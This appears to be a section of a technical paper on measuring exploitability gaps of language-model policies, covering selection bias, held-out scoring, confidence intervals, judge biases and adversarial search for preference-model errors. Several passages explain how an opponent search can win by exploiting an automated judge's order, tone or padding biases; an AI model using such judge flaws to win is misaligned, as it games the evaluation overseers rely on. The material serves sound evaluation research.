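When an evaluator searches for a strong opponent and reports how often it won, the result can miss the true gap in three ways. A win rate measured on a limited number of comparisons is noisy, and noise is about as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. Choosing the opponent with the best measured result favours opponents that got lucky, which raises the estimate. The search may also miss the true best response, which lowers it. The total error is the sum of two differences:

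estimate − gap = (measured win rate of the chosen opponent − its true win rate) + (true win rate of the chosen opponent − win rate of the best response).

Noise and luck both affect the estimate through the first difference, and the second difference is never positive. A reported gap of 0.1 may therefore be above or below the true gap.

Sampling error is easy to reduce when the evaluator fixes the opponent in advance. In the language-model experiments of Tiapkin and colleagues, Nash Prox won 53.4% of its comparisons with Online DPO, with a 99.9% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. Using four times as many prompts would roughly halve that interval.

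### How selection creates a gap

Suppose a prompt has 64 candidate responses, each of which truly beats the policy π half the time. The judge compares each candidate with 25 responses from π, drawn separately for each candidate. Any one candidate has a 2.2% chance of winning at least 18 of its 25 comparisons, but the chance that at least one of the 64 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0216)^64, or 75%. Adding up such probabilities over all possible scores gives an average highest score of 18.3 wins. On average, the highest-scoring candidate therefore appears to win 73% of the time, a gap of 0.23, although no candidate has any advantage.

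*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives a short proof that this bias is always upward. The highest measured win rate is at least as high as the truly best candidate's measured win rate, and the latter is correct on average. The highest measured win rate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best true win rate.

More prompts don't remove the bias if the evaluator picks a separate opponent for each one, because each choice tends to favor a candidate whose estimated win rate is too high by chance. With 500 prompts, the average apparent gap is still 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.226 to 0.234. More comparisons per candidate reduce the bias, but slowly. Quadrupling them to 100 halves it to about 0.12, and reducing it to 0.02 takes 2,500.

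The bias is much smaller when the same opponent must be used for every prompt. With a pool of 64 models that truly tie with π on every prompt, the same 800,000 comparisons would produce an apparent gap of about 0.01. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) study this case for leaderboards, which rank models by their average score over many tasks. They prove that the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. On a software benchmark with 500 tasks, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates of the bias in the top score range from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

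### Choosing on one sample and measuring on another

The remedy is to measure the chosen opponent on comparisons that were not used to choose it. The procedure for 500 prompts and 64 candidates per prompt is as follows.

1. Have the judge compare each candidate with 25 responses from π. This takes 500 × 64 × 25 = 800,000 judge calls.
2. For each prompt, keep the candidate with the highest measured win rate, and discard the measurement.
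3. Draw 100 new responses from π for each prompt, and have the judge compare them with the chosen candidate. This takes 50,000 calls.
4. Average the new results for each prompt, average those figures over the prompts, and subtract one half.
5. Calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the 500 prompt averages.

The responses from π have to be new, because a candidate may have won by happening to suit the 25 responses it was first compared with. Judging the same pairs again would not remove that luck. The evaluator also has to keep the negative values from prompts where the new win rate falls below one half. Counting them as zero would again select for lucky results, and with 100 new comparisons per prompt it would make a true gap of zero look like 0.02.

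Fresh comparisons remove the upward bias, but they cannot correct a bad choice of opponent. Suppose one of the 64 candidates has a true win rate of 70% and the rest still win half the time. With 25 comparisons each, the strong candidate is selected only 38% of the time. In the other cases, an ordinary candidate is selected because it got lucky.

| Average estimate | All 64 candidates tie with π | One candidate wins 70% |
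|---|---|---|
| True gap within the list | 0 | 0.20 |
| Same comparisons for choosing and measuring | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| New comparisons for measuring | 0 | 0.08 |

The estimate from reused comparisons hardly distinguishes a policy with a serious weakness from one with none. The estimate from new comparisons does, but it underestimates the weakness by more than half. Raising the number of selection comparisons to 100 per candidate would find the strong candidate about 95% of the time and bring the estimate to 0.19, but it would take 3.2 million judge calls.

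Van Hasselt (2013) explains in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that no estimator is unbiased for every set of candidates. He proves that estimates from separate samples are never too high on average, and that they can be further from the truth than estimates from reused samples, as in the right-hand column above. He also cites an experiment with a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. Tuning and testing on the same data gave an estimate of 41.7%, while using separate data for each gave 54.2%. An evaluator who wants to claim that a policy has a weakness is much safer underestimating the gap, since the estimate is still a lower bound on average.

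Splitting also leaves less data for each task. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for this bias in randomised experiments, describes a partial remedy called cross-fitting. The evaluator divides the comparisons into two halves, chooses on one and measures on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* and average over many random splits of the test items. Their method assesses a fixed shortlist of prompts or programs for a language model. It spreads weight over the shortlist instead of choosing one winner, because their confidence intervals require weights that change smoothly with the scores. An evaluator could apply the method to a shortlist of opponents, but would need different settings from those in their main experiments. Those settings would give an opponent that wins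 70% of the time only 1.22 times the weight of one that wins 50%, so the result would be close to the average opponent's win rate.

### Confidence intervals clustered by prompt

The 50,000 comparisons in step 3 are not 50,000 independent pieces of evidence about the gap. One hundred comparisons on the same prompt involve the same chosen candidate, and they tend to come out alike. The standard error should therefore treat each prompt as one observation. If w_i is the new win rate at prompt i, w̄ is the average over all n prompts, and the prompts are independent, then

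standard error = √( Σ_i (w_i − w̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

If the chosen opponents win 58% of the time on average, and their true win rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.0092. Treating all the comparisons as independent would give 0.0022, less than a quarter as large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found a similar problem in real evaluations. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping. Prompts can also come in groups, such as translations of the same question, and each group should then count as one observation.

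The interval gives only a lower bound on the gap, because a better opponent may exist. In the example, the estimate is 0.08 and the one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.08 − 1.645 × 0.0092, so the evaluator can report a gap of at least 0.065.

Miller's analysis also shows where extra comparisons are worth their cost. The variance of the estimate is

(variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n,

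where K is the number of new comparisons per prompt. With K = 10, the standard error in the example is 0.011. Raising K to 100 lowers it to 0.0092, and no value of K can take it below 0.0089. Five thousand judge calls would therefore measure the chosen opponents almost as well as 50,000. Halving the standard error takes about 2,000 prompts, and each new prompt needs its own search of 1,600 calls. A trained opponent can answer new prompts without another search, so a large test set costs much less.

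These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. The relevant count here is the number of prompts, so 50 prompts would be too few even with 1,000 comparisons each.

### A split test in matching pennies

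Joshua Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) used a split of this kind in its matching-pennies experiment. Row, who wants the choices to match, picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Every prize is either a base amount or twice that amount, except that Row earns k times the base amount when the choices are Top and Left. Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

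Six models played both roles at three base amounts, with 12 versions of the labels and their order. That makes 216 different prompts. Each open-weight model gave 40 replies to every prompt and each commercial model gave 10, each in a new conversation. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Replies per prompt | Gain without a randomiser | Gain with a randomiser available | Oracle's gain with a randomiser available |
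|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40 | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 40 | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) | 0 to 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) | 0 to 18.5 |
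| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) | 0 to 15.5 |

The split matters even with only two actions. An opponent chosen and scored on the same ten replies would appear to gain about 8% against a Row player that mixed perfectly. Choosing a separate action for each prompt also matters. When k was 2 and Gemma 4 played Row without the randomiser, it picked the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Half of those replies were Top and half were Bottom, so an opponent that played the same action for every prompt would have gained nothing.

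The oracle in the last column is an opponent that knows the model's exact choice probabilities for each prompt. Foster's opponent based its action against each commercial model on only five replies, so it sometimes chose the worse action. Foster's opponent cannot do better than the oracle on average, so its lower limits also apply to the oracle. For Qwen3.8 27B, this raises the oracle's lower limit from 0 to 2.1%.

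These percentages are not exploitability gaps. In a preference game, an opponent can at most double its equilibrium payoff of one half, but in Foster's game with k = 8, a Column player that always chose Left would give its opponent more than four times the equilibrium payoff. Without the randomiser, Nemotron chose Left in 47% of these games, which helps to explain its high figure.

### Estimating the regularised gap

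The log-average formula gives the regularised gap without the evaluator choosing an opponent. The evaluator estimates the gap by averaging over N samples from the reference policy, using measured win rates in place of the true ones. Too few samples bias the estimate down, because the logarithm shrinks occasional high values. Noisy win rates bias it up, because the exponential magnifies results that are high by chance.

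Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use the same estimator to train models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 in place of the win rate. They show that the bias from the logarithm shrinks quickly with more samples if the reference model has a reasonable chance of solving the problem. They draw eight responses per problem and use β = 0.5 for the estimate, but β = 0.001 for training. With β = 0.5, a correct answer has about seven times the weight of a wrong one, whereas with β = 0.001 it would have e^1000 times the weight, and one correct answer would determine the whole estimate. An evaluator can't raise β in the same way, because the regularised gap at β = 0.5 is a different quantity from the gap at β = 0.001.

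*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that such an average needs roughly exp(KL(ν, π_ref)) samples, where ν is the best response to π. With far fewer samples, the average is likely to be much too low. The result assumes that log(ν(y)/π_ref(y)) is about the same for most responses y drawn from ν.

In the earlier example, π is the reference policy and only 1 in 10,000 of its responses beat it, winning 90% of the time. At β = 0.02, the best response almost always gives one of these rare responses. Its divergence is 9.2 nats, and the rule correctly gives a sample size of about 10,000. At β = 0.05, the best response gives a rare response only 23% of the time, so the assumption fails. The divergence is then 1.6 nats, so the rule gives a sample size of five, which is far too few to find the rare responses. The spread of the samples can't be used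 to detect this problem, because if they all tie with π, the estimate and its apparent error are both zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise caution against judging convergence by the variance within the sample.

With many reference samples and m comparisons for each, noisy win rates bias the estimated gap upward by approximately 1/(8mβ) when most matches are close to even. Suppose π is the reference policy and every response ties with it, so that the true regularised gap is zero. With 64 samples and 25 comparisons each, the estimate averages about 0.05 at β = 0.1 and about 0.19 at β = 0.01. At the smaller β, the estimate depends mostly on the few samples whose measured win rates are high by chance, and the bias is almost the same as for best-of-N. Keeping the bias below 0.01 takes about 125 comparisons per response at β = 0.1 and 1,250 at β = 0.01.

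An evaluator can avoid the upward bias by testing one reweighted opponent. The first set of comparisons gives each of the N responses a weight q_i, and a second set gives new win rates w'_i. The quantity

Σ_i q_i w'_i − 1/2 − β( log N + Σ_i q_i log q_i ) + β KL(π, π_ref)

is on average no higher than the regularised gap. The term in brackets measures how unequal the weights are, and on average it is at least the opponent's divergence from the reference policy. In the example where every response ties, this estimate averages about −0.05 at β = 0.1. That is no more accurate than the original estimate, but it cannot make a sound policy look exploitable.

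### What an upper bound would need

To show that the gap is small, the evaluator has to check that no opponent beats the policy by a large margin, which is possible when the opponents form a finite list.

The estimate from reused comparisons is too high on average, so it can serve as an upper limit on the average gap when there are enough prompts to make its random error small. In the example with one strong candidate per prompt, the true value is 0.20, and the estimate is 0.08 from new comparisons and 0.26 from reused ones. When all 64 candidates tie, the one-sided 95% upper limit from 500 prompts is 0.233.

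A guarantee for one particular prompt takes more comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, says that the chance of a true win rate exceeding its measured value by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²) after m comparisons. Adding this chance over M candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true win rate is at most

√( log(M/δ) / (2m) )

above its measured value. For 64 candidates, 25 comparisons each and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.38. Added to an apparent gap of 0.23, it gives a limit of 0.61, which is useless because no gap can exceed 0.5. A margin of 0.05 needs about 1,430 comparisons per candidate, or 92,000 for the prompt. A list ten times as long would need only about 1,890 per candidate, because the number grows with the logarithm of the length.

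The same formula gives about 460,000 comparisons per response when applied to all 200-token texts from a vocabulary of 100,000. That would be feasible for a few responses, but the judge would have to assess all 10^1000 possible responses, because any response left out could win every time.

Samples can still put an upper bound on how common winning responses are. If none of 64 draws from a model beats π, then with 95% confidence the model produces a winning response less than 4.6% of the time. This doesn't bound the plain gap, because an opponent could give a winning response every time, however rare it is under the model.

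Sampling from the reference policy can put an upper limit on the regularised gap, where a rare response counts for less. Each response contributes at most e^(1/(2β)) times its reference probability to the average inside the logarithm, so a useful limit requires well over e^(1/(2β)) samples. The value of e^(1/(2β)) is about 150 at β = 0.1, but about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.01, which is far too many samples to draw.

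## Errors in the judge that supplies the preferences

Evaluators who want to know how people would rate a language model usually have to rely on a judge that only approximates human preferences. The estimated gap then measures how exploitable the policy is under the judge's preferences. An opponent may win under those preferences because the policy has a real weakness or because the judge made a mistake, and a good search for opponents will find both kinds of win.

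### How far errors can move the gap

Let P* be the preference probabilities of the people the judge stands in for, and P̂ the judge's own. Suppose the two differ by at most δ for every prompt and every pair of responses. An opponent's payoff against π is an average of these probabilities, so replacing P̂ with P* changes it by at most δ. The judge's strongest opponent therefore loses at most δ of its win rate when people do the judging, and the gap among people is at least the judge's gap minus δ. The same argument with P̂ and P* exchanged gives the other direction, so

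| gap(π) under P̂ − gap(π) under P* | ≤ δ.

The same bound holds for the regularised gap, because the penalties don't depend on the judge. A policy in exact equilibrium under the judge's preferences can have a gap of up to δ under people's preferences.

The gap can change by the full δ. In the running example, if the judge estimates P(C ≻ A) as 0.7 when the true value is 0.6, an error of 0.1 on a single pair, the gap of always playing A doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

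This bound gives little reassurance, because δ is the largest error on any pair, including pairs no ordinary test would contain. Suppose people prefer every normal response to a nonsense text z 95% of the time, and the judge reverses this preference but is right about everything else, so δ is 0.9. If the reference policy produces z once in a million responses, a test on 10,000 random pairs has only a 2% chance of containing it, and the judge's root-mean-square error over random pairs is about 0.0013. Yet an opponent that always gives z wins 95% of its comparisons when this judge decides them, but only 5% when people do.

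The coverage of an opponent, which Hosseini and colleagues use in their guarantees, also limits how much the opponent can gain from the judge's errors. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference policy, and let C_μ and C_π be the coverage of the opponent and of π. Reweighting those pairs to match μ and π, then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

error in the win rate of μ against π ≤ ε √(C_μ C_π).

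If π is the reference policy, C_π is 1. The best of 64 samples has a coverage of at most about 32, so this search can multiply ε by at most 5.7. An opponent that always gives a one-in-a-million response can multiply ε by 1,000. Searches that can find a policy's rarest weaknesses can therefore also find the judge's rarest mistakes.

Preference models may be especially prone to large errors on particular pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares two ways of learning from the same votes in a toy model where a single score per response determines people's preferences. One method estimates each pair separately, and the other pools all of a response's comparisons into its score. With 100 responses and 25 votes per pair, the largest error is at most 0.49 for separate estimates and 0.08 for scores, with 95% confidence. However, a neural network, unlike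 the separate estimates, shares information between pairs, and scores lose their advantage when real preferences contain cycles.

### Order effects

The order in which a judge reads two responses can affect its verdict. Let J(y, y') be the probability that it chooses y when y comes first. If the judge adds 0.05 to the probability of choosing whichever response comes first, using J as the preference P breaks the rule that P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. A policy then no longer ties with itself, because a copy of the policy wins 55% of the time when its response comes first and 45% when it comes second. If the evaluator always shows the opponent's response first, even an equilibrium policy appears to have a gap of 0.05.

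The remedy is to ask in both orders and average:

P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 [ J(y, y') + 1 − J(y', y) ].

The rule now holds for every pair, but the number of judge calls doubles. Choosing the order at random for each comparison gives the same average with one call, but adds noise. Collecting more comparisons in a fixed order doesn't help. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of extra data removes a systematic bias.

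Averaging over both orders restores the symmetry of the game, but it can't recover a preference between two responses when the judge decided by position alone. A judge that always chooses the first response gives every pair a probability of one half after averaging, so every policy has a gap of zero. If a judge decides by position alone in 30% of comparisons, averaging shrinks every margin by 30%, and a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.07. Order effects can therefore hide a policy's weakness, whereas an opponent that exploits the judge's errors makes the policy look weaker than it is.

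Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured order effects by swapping the order of the answers to 439 questions. From the share of verdicts that changed, they subtracted the share that changed when they resent the same prompt. For five language-model judges from 2026, the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond that baseline, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight were sensitive to order, with up to 24 extra changes in 100.

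*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found larger effects in recent judges. Its data are about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, collected in March and April 2026 with built-in reasoning switched off. Swapping the order of the responses changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies with expert preferences, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. Repeatability is poor evidence that a judge is fair, since Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when asked again, but one position won 69% of its comparisons.

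Position bias also depends on the kind of text being judged. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers responses that contain advertising, eight judges failed to reverse their verdicts correctly in 31% of cases on average, and the best failed in 24%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 56% of pairs in one dataset. Norman and colleagues measured only a small position bias for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, but when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second one in both orders 794 times and the first one in both orders once. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge on the kind of response that the policy and its opponents write.

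The order in which a judge sees two responses matters most when they are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a small difference in quality causes both a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people. On such pairs, averaging over both orders gives a probability near one half, which may be about right.

### Length, tone and other matters of style

Judges from a few years ago tended to favour long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this on MT-Bench, where the correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges. They caution that they used only one set of instructions. Tests on ordinary responses also don't show how judges treat answers deliberately padded with useless text.

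Tests that deliberately pad responses still find an effect on judges' preferences. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to responses and measured a bias of 0.55 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several much more accurate judges. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding, but the five judges from 2026 penalized it, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. An opponent trained against a judge that penalizes padding might learn to be brief even where people want detail.

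Tone had the strongest effect on the typed decision models. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was clearer than the other, with the clearer answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99% to 42%, so the worse answer won more than half the time. The 2026 language-model judges were also biased by tone. But the rewriting may have made some answers less clear. The rewritten answers came from an earlier benchmark, and Lukassen and colleagues did no human checks beyond those already reported for it.

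An invented citation also lowered an answer's chance of winning with the typed models. Adding one to the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer reduced it to 41%. This may not be a bias, since a reader might also distrust a made-up source. The typed models did respond to errors of substance, and breaking the reasoning in an answer lowered its typical probability of winning by 0.83.

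These experiments show that inferior answers can win under automatic judges even when nobody is searching for the worst case. An opponent search would try many more variations and keep those that win, whether or not a person would find value in them.

### Cycles that come from the judge

A judge's preferences can form a cycle even where people would rank the responses consistently. Each response in the cycle loses to another one under the judge's preferences, so a policy that always gives the same one has a gap above zero. A policy that always gives the response people like best may therefore look exploitable.

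Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old, to compare three models' responses to the same instructions. They ran each comparison with the responses in both orders and recorded the judge's probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent with any ranking of the three responses on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models were compared, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent most often when all three models were similarly good.

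The order in which the judge saw the responses caused some of these inconsistencies. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the judgments from both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistencies than choosing an order at random. Some inconsistencies remained on instructions where the order never changed the judge's preference, so its way of comparing responses must also have contributed. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its order bias but produced more cycles.

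Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when they averaged over all instructions, but cycles created by the judge can still affect the gap. Cycles on individual prompts may cancel out when the same model answers every prompt, but they don't cancel out in the unrestricted gap, which takes the worst case at each prompt.

### Verdicts without probabilities

Some judges output only a winner, not the share of people who would prefer it. If such a judge always picks the majority's favourite, a response that 51% of people prefer counts as a certain winner. In the running example, these verdicts turn the game into rock-paper-scissors.

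| Policy | Gap with probabilities | Gap with certain verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.067 | 0 |
| Always A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Always C | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | 0 | 0.083 |

The equilibrium has moved to the uniform policy, and the three fixed responses, whose gaps differed by a factor of three, now appear to have equal gaps. If one response beats all the others, fully certain verdicts don't move the equilibrium, but they still exaggerate the gaps of other policies.

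One-word verdicts are harmless if they vary at random in proportion to the preference probabilities, because averaging repeated verdicts would then recover those probabilities. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats verdicts as such random draws, but in practice judges vary too little. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same preference questions twice, the five language-model judges from 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts, and six of the eight typed models repeated more than 99.7%.

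*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer cycles from averaging over a judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, than from taking the most likely one. But the probabilities can be badly overconfident. Solar Decide, one of the typed models, assigned its verdicts an average probability of 90%, and 67% of them were correct.

### Training models to find the judge's errors

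Formenti and colleagues search for comparisons that a preference model gets wrong, so that people could label them and improve the model. They trained an ensemble of five preference models on separate sets of about 10,000 comparisons each. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the labels in place of people. The search uses the variance of the five models' predictions because computing it doesn't require new labels. On 37,614 comparisons that the ensemble had not seen, its average prediction was wrong 24% of the time overall and 41% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most.

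Two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then played a game on 2,000 training prompts. The Leader was trained to write a response that kept disagreement low. The Follower was given that response and trained to write an alternative that made disagreement as high as possible. A KL penalty discouraged both from departing from their starting point.

Formenti and colleagues tested the trained and untrained players on 2,500 new prompts, with two comparisons per prompt. They flagged a comparison if its disagreement was high enough to rank in the top tenth of the untrained players' comparisons. To find errors, they asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 11 verdicts, in random order, on each of 1,600 comparisons from either pair of players.

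| Share of comparisons | Untrained players | Trained players |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged, and the ensemble is wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Flagged, and wrong where over 80% of verdicts agree | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Ensemble is wrong, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong, although the untrained players' comparisons contained more errors overall. The flags caught about half of the errors in the trained players' comparisons and about an eighth in the untrained players'. Disagreement therefore helps in choosing which comparisons to label, but it misses many errors. The five preference models share a base model and a source of labels, so they can all make the same error, and errors that DeepSeek-V4-Flash shares with them go undetected. Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting the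 errors they find makes the preference models more robust.

The Follower's objective is disagreement, so its win rate is weak evidence about the Leader's gap. An evaluator measuring the gap could instead reward an opponent for winning and penalize it for disagreement. This would steer the search away from comparisons where the judge is unreliable, but the search would also miss any real weaknesses on those comparisons.

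### Checking a found opponent

One way to check for judge errors is to rescore the opponent with a second judge that the search didn't use. Suppose the opponent wins 70% of its comparisons under the first judge and 54% under the second. The policy's gap in the second judge's game is then at least 0.04. The other 0.16 may come from the first judge's mistakes or from a weakness that the second judge doesn't detect, so accepting only what both judges confirm may discard real weaknesses.

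A second judge is also less independent of the first than it appears. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompts' effects on the two groups. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding more judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 82%, according to the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

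People can read a random sample of the opponent's comparisons to check the estimate against the preferences it is meant to measure. Their verdicts can also correct the judge's win rate. If the opponent wins 62% of 2,000 comparisons under the judge, and a random 200 of them give 61% under the judge but 53% among people, subtracting the 8-point difference from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 54%. With one reader per comparison, 200 verdicts leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and a fault that appears on 1% of prompts has a 13% chance of being absent from the sample. Reading only the comparisons with the most disagreement would find more of the judge's errors, but the resulting win rate would not represent the full set of comparisons.

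Human reading is too slow to guide a large search. If people reject the opponent, the evaluator learns that the judge is faulty but still knows nothing about the policy's real gap. The evaluator must then correct the judge and search again.

A KL penalty discourages rare responses during the search, but at common settings it protects only weakly against the judge's errors in the worst case. If π is the reference policy, the coverage inequality allows the penalised best response to multiply the judge's error ε by up to 74 at β = 0.1, and by more than 10^21 at β = 0.01. The penalty also rules out rare responses that people would prefer.

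A KL penalty is even less effective against biases that ordinary responses can exploit. If 5% of the reference policy's responses already have a tone that the judge overrates, an opponent can use that tone every time while diverging from the reference policy by about 3 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.03, so the opponent gains whenever the tone raises its win rate by more than three percentage points.

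## Reading win-rate tables and reported gaps

Papers about training language models on preference games usually report a table of win rates between models but no exploitability gap. Such a table still gives a lower bound on the gap of each model it lists.

### From a table to a gap within a pool

A model's gap within the pool is one half minus the lowest win rate in its row, where the row includes the one half it scores against a copy of itself.

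Tiapkin and colleagues compare four versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned the starting model on example answers, then trained the other three from it with Online DPO, Online IPO (a self-play method that trains a model on pairs of its own responses) and Nash Prox. Each entry below is the win rate of the model on the left, and the last column is calculated from the others.

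| | Starting model | Online DPO | Online IPO | Nash Prox | Gap within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.443 |
| Online DPO | 0.933 | 0.5 | 0.528 | 0.466 | 0.034 |
| Online IPO | 0.936 | 0.472 | 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.063 |
| Nash Prox | 0.943 | 0.534 | 0.563 | 0.5 | 0 |

Apart from sampling error, the three nonzero values are lower bounds on the unrestricted gaps. After subtracting the published 99.9% margins, the bounds are 0.433 for the starting model, 0.017 for Online DPO and 0.046 for Online IPO.

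The zero for Nash Prox means only that none of the other three models beats it on average. Every pool without a cycle contains a model that gets a zero, however weak the models are. Even if coin tosses decided all six comparisons among four models, there would be a 50% chance that one model beat all the others.

The zero doesn't cover every opponent that could be built from these four models. An opponent could use Online DPO's answer on prompts where it tends to beat Nash Prox's, and copy Nash Prox elsewhere. Online DPO wins 46.6% of its comparisons with Nash Prox. If it always wins on 46.6% of prompts and always loses on the rest, this opponent exposes a gap of 0.23, but if it wins 46.6% of the time on every prompt, switching gains nothing. For an opponent that can switch among all three rivals' answers in this way, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.48. Results for each prompt could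 narrow that range, but the averages in the table can't.

### The judge and the dropped comparisons

The gaps in this table are measured in the game defined by the evaluation judge. Tiapkin and colleagues trained with a judge based on Gemma-2-2B and evaluated with the larger Gemma-3-27B. Using a new judge makes it less likely that Nash Prox won by exploiting the training judge's errors, but it also means that the gap of zero is only weak evidence of how close training came to its target equilibrium.

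The settings for each method were also chosen using the larger judge. The selected penalty for departing from the starting model was β = 0.001 for Nash Prox and 0.01 for Online DPO and Online IPO. Nash Prox also has a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of itself, but part of its lead may still come from its greater freedom to leave the starting model.

The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Tiapkin and colleagues dropped the comparisons where its verdict depended on the order, about 40% of the total. Averaging over both orders would instead count each of these as a tie and pull every win rate towards one half. If 40% of each pair's comparisons were inconsistent, the gap of Online DPO would fall from 0.034 to 0.021 and that of Online IPO from 0.063 to 0.038. The ranking would stay the same, but the size of each gap depends on how inconsistent verdicts are handled.

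The published margins may also be too narrow. By Tiapkin and colleagues' formula, a margin of 1.7 percentage points requires about 13,000 consistent judgements per pair of models. Their test set has about 4,220 prompts, so one pair of answers per prompt would leave about 2,500 prompts with consistent verdicts, or 5,100 judgements if each order counts separately. They may have drawn several answers per prompt, but those would not be independent. With 2,500 independent observations, the 99.9% margin is 3.9 points. Online IPO's gap still exceeds that margin, but Online DPO's exceeds only the 95% margin, which is 2.7 points by the same formula.

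### When a baseline and the gap disagree

Many papers compare every model with a single baseline, usually the starting model. Win rates against that baseline can rank models differently from the exploitability gap. In the running example, always playing C beats always playing A but has twice the gap. With A as the baseline, C therefore ranks above A by win rate but below it by gap.

The two rankings would agree if each model had a single strength score and the chance of winning depended only on the difference in scores. A stronger model would then do better both against the baseline and against the opponent in the pool that beats it most often. If the rankings disagree by more than noise can explain, no such scores fit the models.

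The language-model experiment by Zhou and colleagues may be an example. They trained Gemma-2-2B with six methods for ten epochs each and kept the two checkpoints per method that most often beat the reference model. They then compared these checkpoints across methods, using the same judge as in training. The table shows one checkpoint per method, but its gaps are calculated from the full set of results.

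| Model (epoch) | Win rate against the reference | Lowest win rate in the pool | Gap within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient method (8) | 77.4% | 50% | 0 |
| Nash-MD (8) | 72.8% | 44.0% | 0.060 |
| Ordinary self-play with a penalty (6) | 72.8% | 42.6% | 0.074 |
| Magnetic preference optimization (7) | 71.9% | 47.9% | 0.021 |
| Online IPO (6) | 66.8% | 33.8% | 0.162 |
| Nash-MD, one gradient step at a time (4) | 55.2% | 26.2% | 0.238 |
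| Reference model | 50% | 22.6% | 0.274 |

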